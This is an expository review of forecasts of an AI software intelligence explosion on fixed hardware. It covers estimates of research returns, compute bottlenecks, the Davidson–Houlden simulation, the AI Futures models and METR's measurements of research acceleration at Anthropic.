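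Two of the five steps nearly triple r and the other three together cut it by 70%, which leaves it within 15% of its starting value. The two values being so close is not evidence that either is right. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the uncertainty by using a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a burst of progress that ends in three months to one that accelerates sharply.

They also check the estimate by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI, which avoids converting smarter AI into more copies. This gives r between 1 and 2, and they conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in capability. But the check leaves out all three downward steps, which would lower r to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for r above 1 on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth. Eth and Davidson had already lowered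 their best guess for r from a range of 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware.

### When researchers and computers multiply together

AI developers had more researchers and more computing power in each successive year that these estimates cover. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the additional computing power, which would bias the estimates of r upwards.

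Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues looked for one form of this problem in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of a widely used estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They tested whether some improvements are worth more in larger models because they change how quickly performance rises with size. This effect appeared negligible when they fitted statistical models to past results, and they left it out of their main estimate.

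Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the same idea by training models and came to the opposite conclusion. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed later improvements from it one at a time. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, they made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

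Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives a 77-fold advantage. For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch to Transformers. Dividing compute better between larger models and more training data, which also matters more at large scale, added another factor of 3.7. Everything else in their reconstruction adds a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that total, measured logarithmically.

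The Transformer's advantage grew as companies trained larger models, and the usual method of measurement counted that growth as software progress. On frozen hardware, this source of progress would stop at once. Excluding the Transformer, the software progress in the reconstruction comes to about a factor of ten over eleven years, or just over three doublings. A self-improvement loop on fixed hardware could go much further if it found something as good as the Transformer, but it could no longer benefit from increases in compute making an old discovery more valuable.

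Fixed hardware could also make such discoveries harder to recognise. An idea that improves only large models may look ordinary or even harmful in a small test, and researchers without enough compute for a large test might discard it.

At a small, fixed amount of compute, Gundlach and colleagues find perhaps a 20-fold gain over the whole period. That is 4.3 doublings, compared with 11.7 at the expanding frontier. In their fourth step, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 9/16, a ratio based on image-recognition figures. Using 4.3/11.7 instead lowers the final r from 1.2 to about 0.8. This reduction is probably too large, since companies in a real burst would be limited to today's enormous computers, not small ones.

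The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and 2023 compute budgets are about a million times the level at which the fitted curves begin. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer curves by 25% in either direction. But they did not test datasets or anything introduced after 2023, including the shift to models that reason at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates that this shift was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute.

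Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate of software progress depends on the baseline. Measured against LSTMs, a series of ever larger modern models improves by about 63% a year, because the advantage of the modern design grows with size. The same series shows no improvement when measured against ordinary Transformers, because its advantage stays at twofold. The choice of baseline therefore also affects any r calculated from such a growth rate, which could be sizable with LSTMs but would be zero with ordinary Transformers.

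### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Larger computers also let researchers run more experiments, and how much this matters depends on whether thinking can take the place of an experiment.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough compute for ten experiments a month. If every improvement takes one new idea and one experiment, hiring 90 more researchers achieves nothing, because the laboratory still gets ten results a month. In this case, thinking and compute are complements. If the extra researchers can instead work out in advance which experiments would fail, or learn from a small experiment what used to take a large one, results keep rising on the same computers, and the two inputs are substitutes.

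Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per worker when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, a company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like the ideas and experiments in the first version of the laboratory.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort cannot rise above some maximum, however many AI researchers there are. Software growth could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a constant human staff could have set off an intelligence explosion without any AI, which Whitfill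 and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

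The estimated elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute was 2.58. When compute was cheap, companies used far more of it per person, which suggests that thinking and compute replace each other easily.

For the second version of the estimate, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so research would need thinking and experiments in almost fixed proportions.

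The same purchases lead to opposite conclusions because the price of an experiment depends on its size. If the cost of a calculation halves while the largest training runs grow fourfold, an experiment of fixed size costs half as much, but a frontier-sized one costs twice as much. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on compute are therefore taking advantage of a lower price if fixed-size experiments are enough, but paying more for something they can't do without if they need frontier-sized ones.

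It is hard to choose between the two versions. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second, however, rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio itself is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it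 did.

The first version's estimate of 2.58 is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed that calculation, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill consider the case in between, with an elasticity of exactly 1. In that case, extra thinking always helps, but progress is slower if compute does not grow as well. Since they give compute two thirds of the weight in research, they cut every estimate of r to a third. The range from 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the estimate from OpenAI's growth becomes 0.32. In the table at the start of this section, those values correspond to a stall after one to about five doublings. So progress can stall early even if historical estimates of r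 are comfortably above 1 and there is no hard bottleneck.

If compute is a hard bottleneck, the point where self-improvement stalls depends on how much extra research effort can speed up progress before compute limits it. Epoch has objected to forecasts of a software explosion on the grounds that nobody has a good estimate of this maximum speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson quotes this objection and works out an example using a standard formula for complementary inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between research effort and compute is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is today.

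A limit of 30 allows a large burst of progress but not an endless one, because ideas keep getting harder to find and nothing offsets that once research effort reaches its maximum. With Forethought's middle value for how quickly ideas get harder to find, progress would return to its old pace after at most 16 labour-unit doublings, or six to seven doublings of effective compute. This upper bound assumes that research effort is at its maximum from the first day.

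Eth and Davidson give several reasons why compute might not hold research back so much. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, for example, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. They could shift their effort towards prompting, fine-tuning and tools, which need little compute. They could also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

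Experiments that need less compute help only if experiments at the old model sizes remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas at the frontier, a better algorithm doesn't help, because it makes the experimental model and the frontier model more powerful in the same proportion.

Learning from small runs is more promising. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu note that a one-time gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep up with a research workforce that keeps doubling, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that the most valuable ideas may be the hardest to judge from small runs.

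### Training time and data

Companies also need time to train each new system. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one, because companies can choose how long to train. Companies weigh the value of finishing sooner against the cost of chips, and that value would rise sharply in a burst. If software made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

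Shortening training runs uses up fairly few doublings. Cutting a three-month run to one week on the same chips takes a 13-fold gain in efficiency, or a little under four doublings. A burst that would have reached ten doublings would then deliver about six in capability. A burst of three or four might deliver almost nothing if companies retrained weekly, but such a short burst wouldn't require weekly retraining. Companies could also improve a finished model with further training and better tools, though nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

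Data could also run short, probably in some fields before others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems now produce much of their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research partly allows the same approach, since an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

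Cunningham and colleagues discuss Beren Millidge's argument that most past software progress came from better data. Filtering pretraining text looks like a gain that developers can make only once. But they may be able to keep producing new problems for AI to practise on, and AI can help write them. A shortage of data could therefore stall progress in some subjects while the core of the self-improvement loop continued.

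### Beyond the range of the data

Even perfect records of past research would not show how a burst would unfold, because no company has been in a comparable position. At the growth rate that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, a thousandfold increase in staff would take about eight years, during which its spending on compute would grow roughly 40,000-fold. All the estimates of r and of substitution come from a period like this, when compute per researcher rose every year.

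Full automation would reverse this. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking on the same computers, so compute per unit of thought would fall to about a thousandth of its previous level. An elasticity measured while compute was becoming more plentiful may not hold when it suddenly becomes that scarce. The first few extra researchers might save a lot of compute by planning better, leaving almost nothing for the next million to save.

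Ho and Whitfill conclude that economists have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much worse their results are when they have less compute. Other experiments could separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, or test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This last kind is the most relevant to a stall on fixed hardware, but it is also the most expensive, because it requires frontier training runs that only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the whole dispute, since researchers could still use a bad model to interpret good results.

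Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. They could also run the randomised experiment with AI agents in place of people. With agents, a company could test the conditions that matter most, in which research labour grows enormously while experimental compute stays fixed. It can't hire a thousand times as many researchers for a week, but it can come much closer to that by running copies of an AI.

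## Forecasts from expert judgement and simulation

Until companies run such experiments, forecasters have to fill the gaps with judgement, as Davidson and Houlden openly do. They choose a range for each input to their growth model, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the resulting burst. The forecast probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs.

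| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p (how much extra parallel labour helps) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation samples the ceiling evenly over its range. It samples the other three inputs evenly on a log scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 8 is as likely as one between 8 and 32.

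The range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, is the middle estimate of 1.2 divided and multiplied by three. On a log scale, about 58% of that range lies above 1, which is where Davidson and Houlden get their 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation. If a larger reduction for fixed compute lowered the middle estimate to 0.8, the same factor of three either way would make the chance 40%.

### The initial speed-up

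Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five people who work on AI at leading companies expected from the version of full automation that Davidson and Houlden use, in which 30 fast-thinking AI systems replace each researcher. The five expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck, but thought that AI could learn much more from the same compute by designing better experiments and running them at smaller scales. They guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

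The geometric mean of their answers is 5. Davidson and Houlden count this as a tenfold speed-up in software when hardware is fixed. The same five people also estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, and those answers imply a 28-fold speed-up in software.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues asked the reverse question while preparing *AI 2027*, a detailed April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI researchers they interviewed thought a tenth of the compute would slow their work by 40%. With a few more assumptions, this implies a 21-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the speed-up from their own list of possible gains, getting 5-fold for an AI that matches the best programmers and 417-fold for one that matches the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden think their version of full automation is closer to the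 programmer-level AI.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine an AI company with as much compute as today's but fewer researchers, who also have less time to think. Anyone who expects that company to make far less progress should expect a large gain from having more researchers with more time to think. The comparison is imperfect because part of the slow company's trouble would come from using methods suited to today's balance of researchers and compute. An automated company would face a mismatch too, and would have to use some of its extra labour to develop new methods.

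The growth model gives a speed-up of 15. It uses the same guesses about parallel labour and compute as the simulation, so this is not an independent check.

Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 8 is lower than all of these figures except the 5 for an AI programmer. They chose a low value because weaker AI systems will already have sped up research and found some of the easy improvements. That is a good reason for some discount, but they cite nothing that determines its size. There is no burst at the bottom of the range, because doubling the pace of software progress only makes up for the hardware progress that has stopped.

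### The distance to the ceiling

The first of two steps in estimating the ceiling compares AI training with human learning. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 calculations. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI to automate research fully will take 10^28 calculations to train, a tenth of what Epoch thinks the largest developer could manage by the end of the decade. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient. They widen this to between two and six orders of magnitude because both calculation totals are uncertain.

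In the second step, Forethought estimates how much better the best possible learning could be than human learning. It lists seven sources of improvement and guesses a range for each.

| Source of improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized system | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
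| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year.

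This second step is the weakest part of the forecast. The first row accounts for four of the ten orders of magnitude between the low and high totals, and it depends on applying a rule about language models to the brain. Under that rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, a model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data over 30 years, at one a second, so by this rule it is severely short of data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a completely different rule might hold for brains. The last row is also questionable, because better coordination makes a team more capable without making any one system learn more efficiently.

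Gains this large also have little precedent. Epoch found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no example of a much larger fall over any period. But that research measured how little compute developers needed to reach an old level of performance, while the ceiling concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same compute. There may be more room for the second kind of gain, because no algorithm could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one word.

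### What the simulations gave

Davidson and Houlden report the chance that a burst compresses a given amount of AI progress into a given time. Three years of AI progress is about 10 doublings, and ten years is about 33.

| Version of the model | 3 years' progress within 1 year | 10 years' progress within 1 year | 3 years' progress within 4 months | 10 years' progress within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
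| Main | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

They round the main one-year results to 60% and 20%, and say that nobody should take more than one digit seriously.

The feedback loop has little effect on the one-year results. With hardware fixed, achieving three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and about 60% of the range for the initial speed-up lies above 6. Ten years of progress requires a factor of 20, and 17% of the range lies above that. Assuming a constant pace after full automation and no ceiling therefore gives almost the same probabilities as the full simulation. The range for r has nearly as much weight below 1 as above it, so over a year the runs that slow down roughly offset those that speed up.

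Feedback matters much more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

The version with gradual automation starts from today's AI, whose contribution to research grows over five years. Davidson and Houlden raised the middle value of r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away, since software would no longer have used up part of its potential before the simulation began. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rose from 17% or 18% to 32%. Davidson later explained that gradual automation alone slows the burst, but the new inputs more than made up for this. Davidson and Houlden say their conclusion still holds, although the probability nearly doubled.

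These percentages do not give the chance of a stall at a particular point, because a run that gains three years of progress in its first year may keep going for years, and a run that falls short of that may reach it a few months later. With every input at its middle value, the loop makes a little over four years of AI progress in its first year, and at the end of that year it is still improving faster than AI did before the burst.

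The same ranges imply a probability for each stall point, although Davidson and Houlden don't report these. A rough calculation uses their rule for doubling times and counts a loop as stalled once overall AI progress has slowed to its old pace, with hardware still frozen. About 40% of loops stall before 10 doublings, and nearly half of those stall before the first tenfold gain. About 20% stall between 10 and 20 doublings, about 25% between 20 and 33, and a little under 20% go further. The inputs therefore spread the probability almost evenly over the stall points.

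### Why other forecasts differ

Erdil and Barnett expect a much earlier stall. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that progress needs both thinking and data from experiments, and that neither can fully replace the other. They borrow an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They write that, with this value, a software loop would stall before it improved efficiency tenfold, or by about three doublings.

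Lowering the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.7 reduces the maximum speed-up in the earlier formula from about 30 to about 5. With Forethought's middle value for how quickly ideas get harder to find, AI progress would return to its old pace after about two doublings of effective compute.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from this elasticity. Davidson and Houlden fix it at exactly 1 in every run, so their percentages leave out the possibility that most worries Erdil and Barnett, a value below 1. But factories are weak evidence about AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates from AI companies ranged from about zero to 2.58. Erdil and Barnett also note that, of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show that thinking can't replace them. They call the evidence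 low-quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. If research effort were the only input, they would consider a runaway software loop about as likely as not.

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* was at the other extreme. In its median case, AI goes from being able to do all of a company's programming to far surpassing the best AI researchers in eight months. Forethought estimates this gap at six years of AI progress, or 20 doublings. Superintelligence in every field follows five months later, which makes perhaps ten years of progress in 13 months. Only about 20% of Davidson and Houlden's runs are faster, though the conversion into years is very rough. It depends on a guess by Ryan Greenblatt about how much effective compute it takes to move an AI up the ranking of human experts.

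The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced that forecast in December 2025, describes the earlier method. The forecasters listed a series of milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next. They then shortened those times according to how much AI would be speeding up research by then. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

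The new model is built around research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If only taste improves once AI research is fully automated, whether the loop accelerates depends on how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical researchers do, how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, so the loop slows from the start. Doublings get faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% they get faster at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

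Most of the change comes from the rate at which AI's taste improves, which the forecasters now base on how quickly AI has moved from poor to excellent human performance on other tasks. They consider taste a more natural measure than Davidson and Houlden's equivalent number of parallel workers. Their model also lets compute keep growing, so a burst that fades on fixed hardware can still reach superintelligence later. Partly for this reason, 38% of the new runs get from full automation of coding to superintelligence as fast as the old median. (It is a coincidence that this equals the share in which doublings get faster.)

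The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. The model gave a 43% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Lifland raised the chance of the transition taking less than one year only from 26% to 30%.

The latest revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made very fast bursts less likely because it simulates the training run needed before software improvements take effect. The earlier version let improvements take effect without waiting for a new run. Davidson and Houlden had modelled retraining more simply, and it hardly changed their results. Other changes in the update made very fast bursts more likely. After early results from a test of research taste, Lifland raised the estimate of how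 quickly AI's taste improves.

Kokotajlo's forecast for the start of the burst has separately moved earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that his median date for fully automated coding had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the December model, an early start tends to come with a faster burst. Among runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in *AI 2027*'s median case, compared with 17% of all runs. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link, because a later start would give compute more time to accumulate, which could make the burst very fast.

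A simpler model predicts a large total gain in AI efficiency, but not necessarily a burst. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, uses 8 inputs where the AI Futures Model uses 33. In most runs, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, a gain of 10 to 23 doublings. Spread evenly over the nine years from the start of 2026, this is a twofold to sixfold gain each year. Training efficiency already improves about threefold a year, so ten doublings by 2035 could come from steady progress, without a burst that later stalls.

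### Objections to the simulation

When Davidson presented the forecast in an online forum, one critic argued that it looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. The critic said that half the evidence on the initial speed-up came from asking five employees to guess, and that casual readers would assume from the equations and simulation that someone had measured something. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. Davidson agreed that readers could easily overestimate the evidence, and removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as a forecast of exactly how big the explosion would be.

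The same critic saw no reason for the ceiling's range, and asked why better data could make learning 300 times as efficient but not 3,000 or three million times. Davidson conceded that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. People with relevant expertise made some of the guesses by eye, and Davidson called those particularly untrustworthy.

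Davidson still thought the paper offered evidence about when a burst would end. The returns to research may already be too low for progress to accelerate, in which case the burst would be short. Ten orders of magnitude is also a very large gain for machine learning and most other technologies, so r could well fall below 1 before then. Both points support a stall before the ceiling, even if we don't know where the ceiling is.

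Another reader added up the high guesses for the ceiling and got 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 given in the paper. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the final figure of 10, then tested a figure of 16. This hardly changed the chance of three years' progress in one year, but it raised the chance of ten years' progress by about ten percentage points and the chance of more than 15 years' progress in four months from almost zero to about 10%. The ceiling therefore has little effect on whether a burst reaches ten doublings but a large effect on whether it passes 33.

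A deeper problem is that extra copies may not be able to stand in for greater intelligence. A few months into a burst, the best AI might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could produce. To convert ability into numbers of researchers, Davidson assumes that each further gain in ability helps as much as the first. With the paper's middle values, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research about four times as fast. A second calculation, based on the *AI 2027* interviews and one of Greenblatt's estimates, gave only 2.2 times. Davidson took the gap as a sign that the paper might give too much weight to gains in ability, which would make its r too high.

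Readers also asked about the inputs that the simulation holds fixed or combines. Davidson expected tripling compute to make a burst two or three times as fast but hardly any larger, because progress slows quickly once r is below 1. A burst that would have produced ten years of progress in a year might produce eleven. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, though AI might create training material that suits real tasks better than web pages do.

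### What simulation can add

A simulation lets readers see which guessed inputs most affect each outcome. Davidson and Houlden's runs show that better evidence on the initial speed-up would reduce uncertainty about the chance of ten doublings in a year more than better evidence on the ceiling would. Readers who disagree with an input can also change it and see the result, which they can't do with a forecast based on intuition alone.

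A simulation can't improve the guesses used as its inputs, and people who share a model can still disagree. Lifland puts the rate at which AI's research taste improves at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. A reader of their August 2026 update pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecast dates for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work had not converged over the years. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning".

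Running the simulation more times doesn't correct errors in its structure. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speed-up and r independently, but a severe shortage of experimental compute would lower both. The simulation therefore has too few runs in which both are low, which stall earliest, and too few in which both are high. It also assigns zero probability to values outside the chosen ranges. No run has a ceiling less than six orders of magnitude away, and none starts with r below 0.4, although Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's growth falls to 0.32 once it allows for fixed compute.

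## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies can now compare some of these guesses with their own records, because AI already does a large share of their research. If a self-improvement loop were gaining strength, AI's help with research would be making models improve at an increasing pace. The public evidence covers little more than a year and comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and an outside organisation that Anthropic gave access to.

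### How fast the models are improving

The most useful measure of output is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. From Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If better software raises the score as much as an equal gain in computing power, a doubling therefore adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold gain about 15.

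Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), scores on this version rose by about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, and 1.9 times as fast after that, or about 29 points a year. In the terms used here, the time per doubling fell from three and a half months to less than two months, and Anthropic made about two years of AI progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

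*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had eleven weeks of access, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Evidence of fast progress would benefit Anthropic in two ways. It would support the call that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made for the industry to slow down, and it would help the company sell shares to the public, which it was about to do.

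Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could only describe what was missing and how much its conclusions depended on it. Most of the team estimated that the pace had about doubled for well-specified tasks, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

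The 1.9 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which understates its uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either the index had scored Anthropic's older models too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

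The result also depends on when the fast period begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the scores up to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the fast period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, but to 67.4 if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. METR's slope half a year later was still about 29, so only the lower estimate has held up.

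A single jump could account for part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. METR's evidence counts against a jump being the whole explanation. Whether the change is a jump or a steeper slope matters for a stall, because a jump adds its doublings once while a steeper slope adds more every month.

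An overall trend can speed up when none of its parts does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. Something similar may have happened to AI capabilities when companies moved to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Such a change of method would speed up progress without any feedback from AI to research.

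METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. At twice the old pace, this means progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

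None of this shows that the acceleration compounds. A slope on the index that has doubled but stays steady still means exponential growth in effective compute. A note from METR lists the AI researcher Nathan Lambert among those who reserve "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and steady exponential growth would not meet that definition. The next ten doublings will take about 19 months if the present slope continues, or almost three years if it falls back to the old one.

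In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Cotra also finds that if each speed-up brings about the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Crossing the threshold would show that AI research has sped up a lot, but there has been only one such speed-up so far, and the extrapolation needs a series of them.

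### How much AI helps the researchers

Measures of daily work show far larger gains than the index. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and tried several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

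Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI increases their output. By October, in informal polls where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji, their estimates of the gain from its best internal model averaged about twelvefold.

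A twelvefold gain for each researcher can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Forethought's model gives thinking half the weight in software research, so researchers who work 12 times as fast speed up software progress only about 3.5 times. If hardware, which usually supplies half of AI progress, keeps improving at its usual pace, AI progress as a whole becomes 2.2 times as fast. By the same calculation, the fourfold gain from the March survey makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. An emoji poll and a guessed weight can't confirm METR's estimate, but they show how a large gain in researchers' productivity could produce a much smaller gain in AI progress.

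The gains are largest on tests with a fixed goal. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But if such code took up half the running time of a larger project, going from a threefold to a 52-fold speedup would raise the whole project's speedup only from 1.5 times to 1.96 times.

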